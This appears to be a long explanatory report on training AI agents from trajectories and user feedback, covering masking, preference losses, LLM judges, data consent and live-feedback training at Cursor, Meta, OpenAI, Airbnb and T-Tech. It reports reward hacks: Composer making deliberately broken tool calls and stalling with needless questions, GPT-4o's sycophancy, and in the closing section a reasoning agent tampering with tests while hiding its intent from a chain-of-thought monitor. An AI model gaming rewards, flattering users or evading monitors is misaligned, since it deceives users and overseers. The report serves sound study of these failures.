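When developers train on a trajectory, they usually mask the tool results, so the model can still read them but they don't count toward the loss. Without a mask, training on the refund run would teach the agent to predict the lookup's empty result. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that such an agent may invent a tool's result instead of calling the tool. The developer may not notice, because the loss can keep falling smoothly while this happens.

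Masking also helps keep training stable. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports sudden large updates when the environment returned unexpected text that was not masked. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains agents to query databases, also uses the mask to discourage the model from memorising the rows it reads.

Some researchers think full masking wastes information. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) trains on both the agent's commands and the terminal's responses, on the grounds that predicting a response requires the model to anticipate what its command will do. *ECHO* (2026) found that this helped only when the terminal's output had a small weight, between 0.01 and 0.05. At 0.1, the agent stopped improving or got worse, and at 0.2, some runs ended up with commands whose output was easy to predict but no longer useful. Both studies used terminal output, such as file names and test failures. An order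 database contains customers' details, and a model that learns to predict them may later repeat them, so the shop has good reason to keep the mask.

Length is another difficulty because the log-ratio of a continuation is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. If training raises each token's log-probability by 0.01 on average, the log-ratio rises by 2 for a continuation of 200 tokens and by 20 for one of 2,000. Small changes across a long run can therefore outweigh a large change at the one step that mattered.

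*Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 151 phone tasks. People completed each task twice, first as a user who cared most about privacy and then as one who cared most about convenience. The privacy run often contained extra steps, such as refusing a permission, so the researchers filled the gaps in the shorter run with placeholders. Ordinary DPO scored 31.9 for following the user's preference, below the 36.9 of a model trained only to imitate the runs. Ignoring steps where the preferred run had a placeholder, and giving more weight to steps that affected privacy, raised the score to 46.2.

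The study's design caused part of the problem with placeholders, since DPO can compare whole continuations of different lengths without them. The test set was also small, and some of the published percentages are consistent with a total of 27 tasks. The more useful result for a shop is that many neutral steps can obscure a few decisive ones, which is also a reason to keep pairs short. The pair in the refund example could end after the agent's next action.

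### Good and bad labels without pairs

Reviewers can often tell that a run is bad without being able to produce a better one. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a loss that only needs each output to be labeled desirable or undesirable. The loss compares the output's log-ratio with a reference point, which measures how far the model has moved overall from the frozen copy. Training pushes the log-ratios of desirable outputs above that point and those of undesirable outputs below it.

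KTO matched or outperformed DPO on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. It also matched DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples, which matters if a team has collected many complaints and few good runs. KTO weights desirable and undesirable examples separately, so a team can make the rarer kind count for more. The tests covered chat responses and answers to problems such as mathematics, which are much shorter than most agent runs.

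Without pairs, however, the labels can become correlated with the tasks. If most of the bad runs concern refunds and most of the good ones concern delivery dates, the model may learn to avoid language associated with refunds. A pair prevents this because both continuations respond to the same customer. A team that uses single labels should at least collect good and bad runs for each kind of request.

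*DEPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied KTO to agents and used score thresholds to choose the examples. Its runs came from WebShop, a simulated online shop, and BabyAI, a simple grid world, which both score each run from 0 to 1.

| | Desirable | Undesirable | Discarded for a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Score of 1 and fewer than 7 steps | Score from 0.7 up to 0.9, and more than 7 steps | Below 0.7 |
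| BabyAI | Score of at least 0.9 and fewer than 7 steps | Score from 0.7 up to 0.9, and more than 7 steps | Below 0.7 |

The thresholds are meant to leave a gap in quality between good and bad examples, so that the model gets a consistent training signal. WebShop has a gap between 0.9 and 1. BabyAI has none, because a run that scores 0.90 can be desirable and one that scores 0.89 undesirable, so only the number of steps clearly separates good runs from bad ones.

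DEPO also gives desirable runs a bonus for using fewer steps and fewer tokens per step. With Qwen2.5-7B in BabyAI, success rose from 58% under ordinary KTO to 75%, a relative gain of 29.3%. The paper's introduction describes the 29.3% as a gain over a model trained only to imitate good runs, but that model succeeded 47% of the time, so the gain over it was about 60%. With Llama-3.1-8B, DEPO improved on KTO by only one or two percentage points. Llama's average WebShop score was 0.72 after DEPO, compared with 0.79 after imitation alone, although it completed slightly more tasks.

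The thresholds would suit a monitoring team poorly. They keep the near misses and discard the worst runs, which a safety team would most want to prevent, as having little training value. If an agent deleted a customer's account, the run might score 0, and this method would exclude it from the training data.

### Which part of a long run deserves the blame

A label can apply to a whole run, one turn or one step. Credit assignment means deciding how to divide the credit or blame for a result, and it becomes harder as runs grow longer.

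| Label applies to | Refund run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run | Bad | The reasonable first lookup gets the same blame as the false statement |
| Turn | Both turns bad | The label does not separate the repeated lookups from the refusal |
| Step | First lookup acceptable, repeated lookups and both refusals bad | Someone has to judge every step, and some harm appears only later |

Whole-run labels are the easiest to collect, because a test or a customer can supply them, but they lack detail. *ReGRPO* (2026) makes up for this by taking correct steps, introducing a plausible error such as the wrong column in a table, and adding a correction and an explanation of exactly what went wrong. But these errors are invented, and a deployed agent may make different ones.

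Turn-level scores suit tasks in which the user keeps changing the request. In the travel tasks of Shen and colleagues, a conversation could have 15 user turns and more than 150 tool calls. They scored each turn by the share of requirements that the itinerary met, and gave it zero if the plan was basically infeasible. A late turn can score well just because the plan was already good, so their training method emphasises the change in score from one turn to the next. If an agent scored 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, the last turn would count as a setback despite its fairly high score.

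This, together with two ways of normalising the scores, improved a 32-billion-parameter model by more than 10 percentage points over imitation training alone under lenient marking, and by more than 5 under strict marking. Judging by score changes can also miss a fault. In the refund run, both refusals would score zero, so the score wouldn't change and the second would look neutral, even though the customer had just given the agent a reason to check again.

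Step labels allow the most precise correction, but a team cannot create them just by marking every tool error as bad. *Davinci-Tool* compared runs before and after training on tasks where the agent had recovered from failure. The share of tool calls that returned explicit errors fell from 11.1% to 1.0% in simulated retail tasks. On another benchmark, MCP-Atlas, that share rose from 14.4% to 16.0%, but the agent also made more calls per task and its empty retrievals fell from 37 to none. Penalising every error on MCP-Atlas would have discouraged some of the exploration that accompanied success.

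None of this evidence shows how well such training works on real customer records. The travel, WebShop and BabyAI results come from simulations, and the privacy study used people playing roles. Real users may change their minds without saying so or leave before the result is clear, and a company may never learn whether the run succeeded.

### Can a model judge whole trajectories?

People cannot compare enough runs to train a large model, so developers often use another model to judge which of two trajectories is better. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) presents Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark for such judges. It contains 1,171 pairs of trajectories, with the same task and tools for both agents in each pair. The pairs test planning, recovery from errors, refusal of unsafe requests, and recognising when tools are irrelevant or unavailable.

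The best judge, Qwen-Plus, chose the better run 69.96% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. No judge was reliable on every kind of run. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy on safety refusals, at 84.8%, but scored 45.8% on difficult multi-turn planning conversations. Qwen-Plus had the highest accuracy on those conversations, at 68.8%, but only 55.9% on safety refusals. A developer could reasonably use different judges for different kinds of run.

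The judges' accuracy fell sharply when the input exceeded 32,000 tokens, and several did worse than chance. Two typical failed runs from *SearchAuditor* would together far exceed that length, so short pairs that begin at the faulty step would also help with this problem.

Some of the judges' mistakes would teach an agent bad habits. The judges often preferred unnecessary tool calls to a direct answer, and they rewarded agents for repeating a failed call unchanged. Such a judge might prefer an agent that runs the same lookup three times to one that asks the customer for their email address. In long runs, judges also tended to overlook a safety violation at the end if the agent had been helpful until then.

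A judge that labels 70% of pairs correctly would reverse about 300 labels in 1,000 pairs. If two such judges made independent errors and the team kept only the pairs on which they agreed, about 580 pairs would remain, of which 90 would be mislabelled. The error rate would fall from 30% to about 16%. Judges with the same bias towards extra tool calls would make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

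The benchmark may understate how well judges do on ordinary pairs, because Wang and colleagues deliberately included bad runs that closely resembled good ones. About 70% of the trajectories came from agents attempting the tasks, and the rest from edits or rules that introduced errors. Models supplied the initial labels. Two people then judged 291 of the pairs and agreed well with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 to 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement after correcting for chance). Their agreement supports the claim that the pairs have a clear answer, but it does not measure how often they agreed with the models' labels.

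### What flagged cases leave out

Even with correct labels, training can make the agent's decisions worse if the selected runs are not representative of the rest. Customers complain when the shop wrongly refuses a refund, but rarely when it pays one they were not entitled to. A training set built from complaints therefore contains many cases where the agent should have paid and few where it should have refused.

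Suppose the shop has 10,000 refund conversations and its signals flag 500 of them. Reviewers read 100 flagged conversations and 100 random unflagged ones. Paying the refund was correct in 80 of the 100 flagged conversations and 30 of the 100 unflagged ones.

| | All conversations | Reviewed | Conversations that each reviewed one represents | Payment correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 100 | 5 | 80% |
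| Unflagged | 9,500 | 100 | 95 | 30% |

If the shop trains on all 200 conversations equally, payment is the right answer in 55% of the examples. Weighting each conversation by the number of conversations it represents gives (5 × 80 + 95 × 30) / 10,000 = 32.5%, which is a better estimate of the share across all its customers. An agent trained on the unweighted set might become too generous. The shop can multiply each pair's DPO loss by the same weights.

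Full reweighting would give the 100 flagged conversations only 5% of the total influence, although the shop selected them because they showed what needed fixing. The uneven weights would also make the results less stable. By a standard approximation, the 200 conversations would provide about as much information as 110 chosen at random. A sensible compromise is to use full weights when measuring the agent and milder ones when training it.

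Weighting the examples cannot make up for a group the shop never sampled. If reviewers read only flagged runs, the training set would contain none of the polite mistakes that customers accepted. Adding randomly chosen runs fills some of that gap. Successful runs also show the model what it should keep doing, including proper refusals, which look much like wrongful ones. Annotators in the signals study considered few runs exemplary, so a team should not assume that runs in which customers say thanks will provide enough good examples. The team could check randomly chosen successful runs against the order database and pair a proper refusal, as the preferred response, with an unjustified payment.

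### Whose records a developer may use

The company that trains the model often does not own the conversations, and its right to use them depends on the customer's plan. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that people on its Free, Pro and Max plans could choose whether it trained on their new chats and coding sessions. It would keep the data for up to five years if they agreed and for 30 days otherwise. The change did not apply to its business plans or API. OpenAI has used conversations from individual ChatGPT accounts unless the user opted out, and business and API data only if the customer opted in.

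Coding tools have followed a similar pattern. GitHub announced in March 2026 that from 24 April it would train on interactions from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opted out. The change did not apply to Business and Enterprise users. Cursor has used a setting called Privacy Mode, which prevents training on a user's code when it is on. All these companies can revise their terms, and some may already have done so. A developer should store the terms and settings that applied to each run, and check the current contract before reusing the run.

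Permission to keep a record is also different from permission to train on it. A company may keep a conversation to investigate abuse even though its contract forbids training on it. Under European data protection law, a company that collected personal data for one purpose needs a legal basis to use it for another.

The EU's AI Act also requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to log events automatically. Their providers and the organisations that use them must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. An ordinary refund agent would probably fall outside the high-risk category.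 Even for high-risk systems, the duty to log does not give anyone permission to train on the logs.

Tool results need particular care because they can contain passwords, addresses and other people's records that the user never typed. Masking them reduces the risk of memorisation but does not remove it, since the agent may copy a password into its own message or next tool call, which are included in the loss. Wang and colleagues excluded runs that required private credentials, searched the tool results for personal information and secrets, and removed ambiguous cases.

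Redaction can also remove the evidence of a fault. If a filter replaced order number 0041872 with the word "ORDER", nobody could see that the lookup tool had dropped two zeros. A made-up number of the same length that also starts with two zeros would protect the customer and keep the fault visible.

By the time a customer withdraws consent or asks for deletion, the conversation may have produced a judge's verdict, a written correction and several preference pairs. Zheng and Yang propose storing each judgment with the evidence, criterion and judge model behind it. With that record, the developer could find and delete everything that came from the conversation, and could also see which labels to redo if the judge proved unreliable. Deleting a pair does not remove its effect from a model already trained on it, so the developer would have to retrain the model or wait for the next version.

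These exclusions change what the agent learns. If business customers produce 60% of a coding agent's work and their contracts forbid training, the usable records come entirely from the other 40%. Those users may have smaller projects, fewer internal tools and looser permissions. Reweighting the records cannot correct for this because none of them come from business runs. The developer can build simulated company projects, pay people to carry out realistic tasks or ask some customers to opt in, but the resulting data may still differ from the excluded work. The developer therefore needs to test the agent separately on business tasks before assuming that an improvement among individual users will carry over.

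## Products that train on users' responses

A company can also label runs without reviewers, based on what users do next. If a programmer keeps the agent's code, the run counts as good, and if she deletes it or complains, the run counts as bad. These labels cost almost nothing, and companies can collect huge numbers of them. In most of the public accounts the users are external customers, but in two they are a company's support staff.

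### Accepted suggestions in Cursor Tab

Cursor sells a code editor with a built-in AI agent. It first trained on users' live responses with Tab, a simpler feature that suggests the programmer's next edit, which she can accept by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day (Jain, 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*), so Cursor gets a lot of data on which suggestions succeed.

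Jain gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when p, the probability that the user accepts it, is above 25%, so the model learns to show nothing when p is lower. Cursor can move this threshold by changing the rewards. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size.

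To raise the average reward, J, Cursor estimates how J changes with the model's weights, θ:

∇J(θ) = average of [ R(s, a) × ∇ ln π(a | s, θ) ]

Here s is the state of the code, a is what the model does, R is the reward, and π is the probability the model gives a. Each update makes rewarded actions more probable and penalised ones less probable. The formula holds only if the actions come from the model that Cursor is updating, which is why Cursor wants on-policy data. If the old model made a suggestion 50% of the time and the updated model makes it 5% of the time, data from the old model would give that suggestion ten times too much weight. Cursor therefore released each new version to users before calculating the next update, and in September 2025 each round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

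The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes over the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The benefit was fewer bad suggestions. As a hypothetical example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70.

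A high acceptance rate is not always a good sign. The original version of GitHub Copilot, a competing product, aimed for the highest rate possible. GitHub's *The road to better completions* acknowledges that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how many of the accepted characters stay in the code.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is the model behind Cursor's own coding agent, which edits files and runs commands. Cursor trains it mostly in simulated coding sessions. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described an additional method that uses real sessions, because a programmer is much harder to simulate than her computer. One cycle has five steps:

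1. The editor logs how users respond to the current version of the model.
2. Cursor's data systems turn billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. The training system calculates new weights for the model.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its test suites to look for significant regressions. One of these is CursorBench, whose tasks come from the work of Cursor's own engineers.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and begins again.

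The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. As with Tab, the speed keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues still found the rewards noisy and needed large batches to make progress. They warn that older data would also make it easier to push a behaviour beyond the point where it helps.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. Agent edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not give the number of users, the length of the test, the starting rates or confidence intervals. They also do not explain how long an edit had to remain to be counted or how they identified dissatisfied messages.

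Detecting effects this small takes a large sample. If users had kept 80% of edits before (another invented figure), a relative rise of 2.28% would bring the share to 81.8%. With 1,000 edits in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.4 percentage points, nearly twice the difference. With 100,000 in each group, it would be about 0.3 points. Cursor has enough traffic for the larger test, so chance is probably not the main problem. A more serious limitation is that the reward also came from users' responses, so the test may mostly show that training changed the behaviour it targeted. Users may also have complained less just because the agent was faster.

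It is also unclear how much live training contributes to Composer today. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in simulated sessions, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor used the same approach for Composer 2.5.

### Failing on purpose

Live training also produced two reward hacks. The first arose because Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward.

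Suppose a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and a broken call is discarded and earns 0. If the agent has a 20% chance of success, trying earns 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 on average, which is worse than making a broken call. If the chance of success is p, trying earns 2p − 1 on average, so the broken call is the better choice whenever p is below 50%.

| Chance of success | Value of trying | Broken call if discarded | Broken call if counted as a failure |
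|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 80% | +0.6 | 0 | −1 |

Training never used the examples with broken calls, so it could not have rewarded those calls directly. More likely, each penalty for a failed attempt lowered the probability of valid attempts on similar tasks, and some of that probability shifted to broken calls.

Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. In the simplified version, a broken call is now worth −1, so trying is better than making a broken call whenever the chance of success is above zero. But the agent would then attempt even a task with a 1% chance of success, when it would often be better to tell the user that it can't do the task. Tab's reward suggests a remedy because it assigns a value to showing nothing. If honestly admitting this had a reward of −0.5, it would be the best choice whenever the chance of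 success was below 25%.

Other data-cleaning rules could have the same loophole. Chen and colleagues advise leaving out environment failures, such as a full context window. This is sensible for a single batch of preference pairs, but in a continuous loop, an agent that can cause such a failure might learn to do so whenever a task is going badly. Developers should therefore track how many runs they discard and check whether most come from difficult tasks.

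### Questions instead of edits

In the second hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. This hack was subtler because asking clarifying questions is often the right thing to do.

Suppose the user has a 40% chance of keeping an edit, so that with the same rewards the edit is worth −0.2. Asking a question is worth 0, so it looks better than editing. If the answer raises the chance to 90%, the edit is worth +0.8 and the question was useful. But if the answer raises it only to 45%, the edit is still worth −0.1, and asking another question looks better again. The agent can keep asking without being penalized for the delay. Cursor found that the incentive to ask never reversed, and that without a correction the share of replies with edits would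 have fallen sharply.

Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward, but has not published the change. One possible change is to subtract 0.1 from the reward for each question. A question that raised the chance of success to 90% would still be well worth asking, while two useless questions would lose as much reward as the risky edit. The right penalty is hard to set, because a high one would make the agent guess what an ambiguous request means.

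This hack would be hard to find by reading individual runs, because each question might look reasonable. Cursor found it in an aggregate measure, the percentage of replies that contained edits. A team that trains on live responses therefore needs to track ordinary behaviour as well as failures.

### Work that nobody checks

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, because a model can exploit any part of the production system, from data collection to the reward. But they argue that hacks are also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving," so each attempted hack reveals a flaw in the system, as a bug report would.

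The two known hacks support this only weakly. Cursor found the excess of questions through its own monitoring, and does not explain in the post how it found the broken calls. Monitoring can also reveal odd habits in simulated training. Cursor reports that Composer 2 began to leave long reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal, and that the company sometimes added rewards to correct such habits.

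Both hacks also left the user's task visibly unfinished. Users are much less likely to object to work that looks finished but contains a hidden fault. Suppose one agent gets 80% of its edits right and makes its mistakes obvious, so users keep 80%. Another gets 70% right, but users notice a third of its mistakes and keep 90%. Training on kept edits would favour the second agent. Users may also keep a mediocre edit because fixing it would take more effort than living with it.

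Jackson and colleagues argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it by definition improves the model. A programmer wants code that works, but the reward can reflect only what she has noticed about the code.

Waiting longer before scoring an edit would reveal more faults, but it would conflict with the need for fresh data. On a five-hour cycle, a bug that appears after three days came from a model that is now about 14 releases old. Cursor could still use later evidence to check whether the edits users kept were correct, even if that evidence arrived too late for on-policy training.

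Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents work for hours in the background, because users will judge a complete result. This may hold for results that users can easily test, but a user who receives several hours of work at once has more to check and may inspect a smaller share of it.

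### Hearts and goodbyes

An experiment at Meta shows in much more detail what training on approval does to a model. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot as the sign of approval. They chose it partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later.

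About 0.1% of replies receive a heart. The researchers trained a model to predict which ones would, and used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to three versions of the chatbot, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | 95% interval | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
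|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | — | — | — | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | +0.7% to +19% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | +19% to +37% | −16% | 2.8% |

The largest increase is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The intervals may also be somewhat too narrow, because they treat each prompt as independent even though one user can send many.

People often gave a heart as they ended a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version trained with the most weight on hearts learned to say goodbye unnecessarily, sometimes several times in a row. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Composer, by contrast, learned to ask more questions, so the direction of a side effect depends on which user response a company rewards.

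Before training on hearts began, the heart predictor's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the live rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. None of those versions had trained directly on hearts. Once training began, hearts increased, as predicted, but they became a worse guide to quality. A team that validates a signal on old models therefore has to check it again after training on it.

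The predictor also gave low scores to some proper refusals, since users rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has refused their request. Han and colleagues found that filtering out such cases made little difference, so they relied on the separate safety reward instead. A shop that trained its refund agent on customers' thanks would likewise need a separate reward for following the refund policy.

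### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a related problem on a much larger scale, also in chat without tools or long tasks. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The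 ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them.

OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with and without the ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

The model generally did well in offline evaluations, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and the A/B test relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Learning to win approval would make a model sycophantic and also improve its results on those measures. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

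By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, then on Monday began a full rollback, which took around 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes to try models with volunteers first. It had promised in its first account to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. That should help with advice that users come to regret, but users who never discover the harm may remain satisfied.

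Reward and test can overlap for agents too. If a company trains an agent on the edits that users keep, then approves a release because users keep more edits, it is judging the agent by the same measure it trained on. It needs at least one important measure that training does not target, such as expert review or later bug reports. Agents can also please users in ways that a chatbot cannot, for instance by paying an unjustified refund or reporting that a failed test passed. Experiments with simulated users examine more serious forms of this, including manipulation.

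Agents are easier to check in one respect, because a company can often compare what they did with a database or run their code. But their mistakes are harder to reverse, because rolling back the model doesn't recover money that the agent refunded. Frequent releases also complicate the rollback itself. In the four days between the start of the GPT-4o release and its rollback, a company that releases a new version every five hours could release 19 versions, each trained partly on responses to the one before.

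### Airbnb's support staff

Support staff can give more reliable labels than customers because they know the company's policies and deal with the consequences of a bad reply. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this at Airbnb in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, whose title uses "agent" to mean a human support worker. An AI system finds relevant documents and drafts two replies, and a worker decides what to send to the customer.

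Workers also record four judgments about each case:

- which draft is better, and by how much;
- whether they would use it, and why;
- whether the documents behind it were relevant;
- what information was missing.

In the trial, 40 workers serving customers in the United States annotated more than 5,000 cases. A language model and human reviewers looked for contradictions, such as a worker who preferred one draft but sent the other. Airbnb then trained its search and writing models on the results, using a preference method similar to DPO. The time needed to update the models fell from three months to weeks.

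| | Before training | Trained on separately collected labels | Trained on labels from live work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents among the first 75 | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap with the sources that people cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

The model trained on live labels did best on every measure, but Airbnb's older method of collecting labels would have provided about 60% of the gain in helpfulness. The test cases came from the new process, which may have favoured that model. Workers adopted 4.5% more of the new model's drafts, but Zhao and colleagues do not report whether customers' problems were solved more often.

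In a separate comparison, training on drafts that workers clearly preferred raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the citation score from 0.123 to 0.109. When Airbnb kept only examples in which the worker also adopted the draft, helpfulness was 0.718 and the citation score rose to 0.137. Workers may judge a draft more carefully when they are going to send it to a customer. A shop with human staff could similarly give more weight to replies its staff sent than to replies they only liked.

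Labeling a case takes about six minutes if we add up the median times for the four steps, or about 16 if we add up the averages, though some of the longer times may include interruptions. At 11 cases a day, each worker spends between one and three hours annotating. Zhao and colleagues found that these workers remained about as productive as their coworkers, but acknowledge that the workers could tire of annotating over a longer period.

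### A trial with a control group

The strongest evidence from a deployed agent comes from *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026). Researchers at T-Tech trained an agent to answer questions about a referral programme, using human operators' past replies instead of customers' reactions. Operators may know things that the agent cannot look up, so the researchers checked 8,680 factual claims in these replies. The records available to the agent fully supported 74.8% of them.

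Only supported claims counted towards the reward. The main part of the reward was p × (0.3 + 0.7c), where p is the share of the agent's claims that its evidence supports, and c is roughly the share of the operator's supported claims that the agent's answer covers. An answer scores 0.65 if all its claims are supported and it covers half of the operator's supported claims. It scores 0.5 if it covers all of the operator's supported claims but only half of its own claims are supported.

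For nine days, T-Tech randomly assigned 19,118 customers to five systems.

| System | Conversations closed without an operator | Operator time per customer | Critical errors in reviewed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing scripted bot | 63.3% | — | — |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.2% | −29.2% | — |
| T-Tech's model, trained to imitate GPT-5.5 | 82.2% | −26.9% | 3.1% |
| T-Tech's model, with a reward for matching operators' answer templates | 78.6% | −11.0% | 2.8% |
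| T-Tech's model, final reward | 84.4% | −28.6% | 0.9% |

An eight-day trial then compared the final model with the scripted bot, with about 17,500 conversations for each. The final model closed 80.8% of its conversations without an operator, compared with 63.3% for the bot, a gain of 17.5 percentage points (95% interval 16.4 to 18.8). The trial compared complete systems, so the gain can't all be attributed to training on the operators' replies. In the first trial, GPT-5.5 did slightly better than the final model without any training by T-Tech. Training mattered because it let T-Tech replace GPT-5.5 with a model it could run itself, and that model made fewer critical errors than the one that only imitated GPT-5.5.

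The template reward shows the risk of relying on measures that only appear to track quality. A judge that T-Tech had calibrated against human ratings preferred the answers of the model trained with this reward in 74.2% of the comparisons without a tie, but that model closed fewer conversations and saved much less operator time than the final model.

Closed conversations are an imperfect measure too. If the kettle customer gave up after the second refusal, her conversation would count as a success. Stoianov and colleagues recognise this and also tracked the share of customers who made contact again within 48 hours, which fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. Expert reviewers found at least one error in 9.3% of the new agent's conversations, compared with 25.9% of the scripted bot's. These results make it unlikely that the agent was merely getting rid of customers.

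A company that rewarded closed conversations directly would also penalise an agent for passing a difficult case to a person. *CARE* (2026), which describes a process for improving customer-service agents, treats the rate of such handoffs as a secondary measure because a handoff can be the correct outcome. Its main live measure is user satisfaction, which an agent could raise by refunding everyone, but the process also includes checking each decision in a set of simulated runs before release. The refund shop could run a similar check after release by comparing a random sample of closed conversations with its order table.

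## Experiments on training against a monitor or a user's approval

T-Tech checked its agent's results against repeat contacts and expert reviews. A developer that trains on a monitor's verdicts needs a similar independent check, because the monitor will flag less whether the agent behaves better or only looks better to it. Nearly all the evidence on which of these happens comes from laboratory training runs, many with small models that answer in a single turn, so it may not carry over to large agents that work for hours.

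### Why fewer flags can mean two things

The worry about training on flags rests on three premises:

1. Every monitor makes errors, so some misconduct goes unflagged.
2. Some of the misconduct that the monitor misses is within the agent's reach, so the agent will occasionally produce it during training.
3. Training penalises only the runs that the monitor flags.

If all three hold, an agent can avoid the penalty by behaving well or by misbehaving in ways that the monitor misses. The agent does not have to intend to deceive. If hidden misconduct comes up by chance and receives a higher reward than honest work, training makes it more common.

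Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10% of its runs, and a monitor with 90% recall and no false alarms flags 9% of runs. The developer trains the agent on these flags, and the monitor then flags 1% of runs.

| | Before training | After, if conduct improved | After, if the agent learned to evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with misconduct | 10% | 1.1% | 5% |
| Monitor's recall | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Runs flagged | 9% | 1% | 1% |
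| Runs with unflagged misconduct | 1% | 0.1% | 4% |

In the last column, total misconduct has halved but unflagged misconduct has quadrupled. The flag rate is the same in both outcomes.

People can audit a random sample of unflagged runs to determine whether the agent improved or learned to evade the monitor. In 200 such runs, they should find about eight cases of misconduct if the agent learned to evade, and probably none if it improved. If they treat two or more cases as evasion, they would be wrong about 2% of the time for an improved agent and less than 1% of the time for an evasive one. A sample of 200 is enough here because misconduct is common in the example. Detecting rare misconduct would require a far larger sample.

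A held-out monitor is cheaper. One with 80% recall would flag 8% of runs before training. After training, it would flag about 0.9% if the agent's conduct improved, or 4% if the agent learned to evade. These figures assume its recall stays at 80%, which is not guaranteed.

### Penalising the chain of thought

The best-known experiment, by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, is described in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). The agent was a reasoning model in the same class as o1 and o3-mini, then among OpenAI's most advanced. It received partly written software and had to make all the unit tests pass, which it could also do by tampering with the tests. GPT-4o monitored it.

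One version of the monitor saw only the agent's actions, such as its edits and commands. Another also read the chain of thought and was far more effective, because the agent often stated its plan openly there. It caught nearly every hack that the first version caught and many others. During training, the agent found two hacks that worked in nearly all the environments. After staff fixed the bugs that allowed them, the hacking rate fell sharply.

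The researchers also penalized the agent during training when the monitor flagged its reasoning. The agent completed more tasks honestly and cheated less often than an agent trained without the penalty, but the monitor could detect almost none of the cheating that remained. In one example, the reasoning reads like ordinary debugging, and then the agent edits a test so that it checks nothing.

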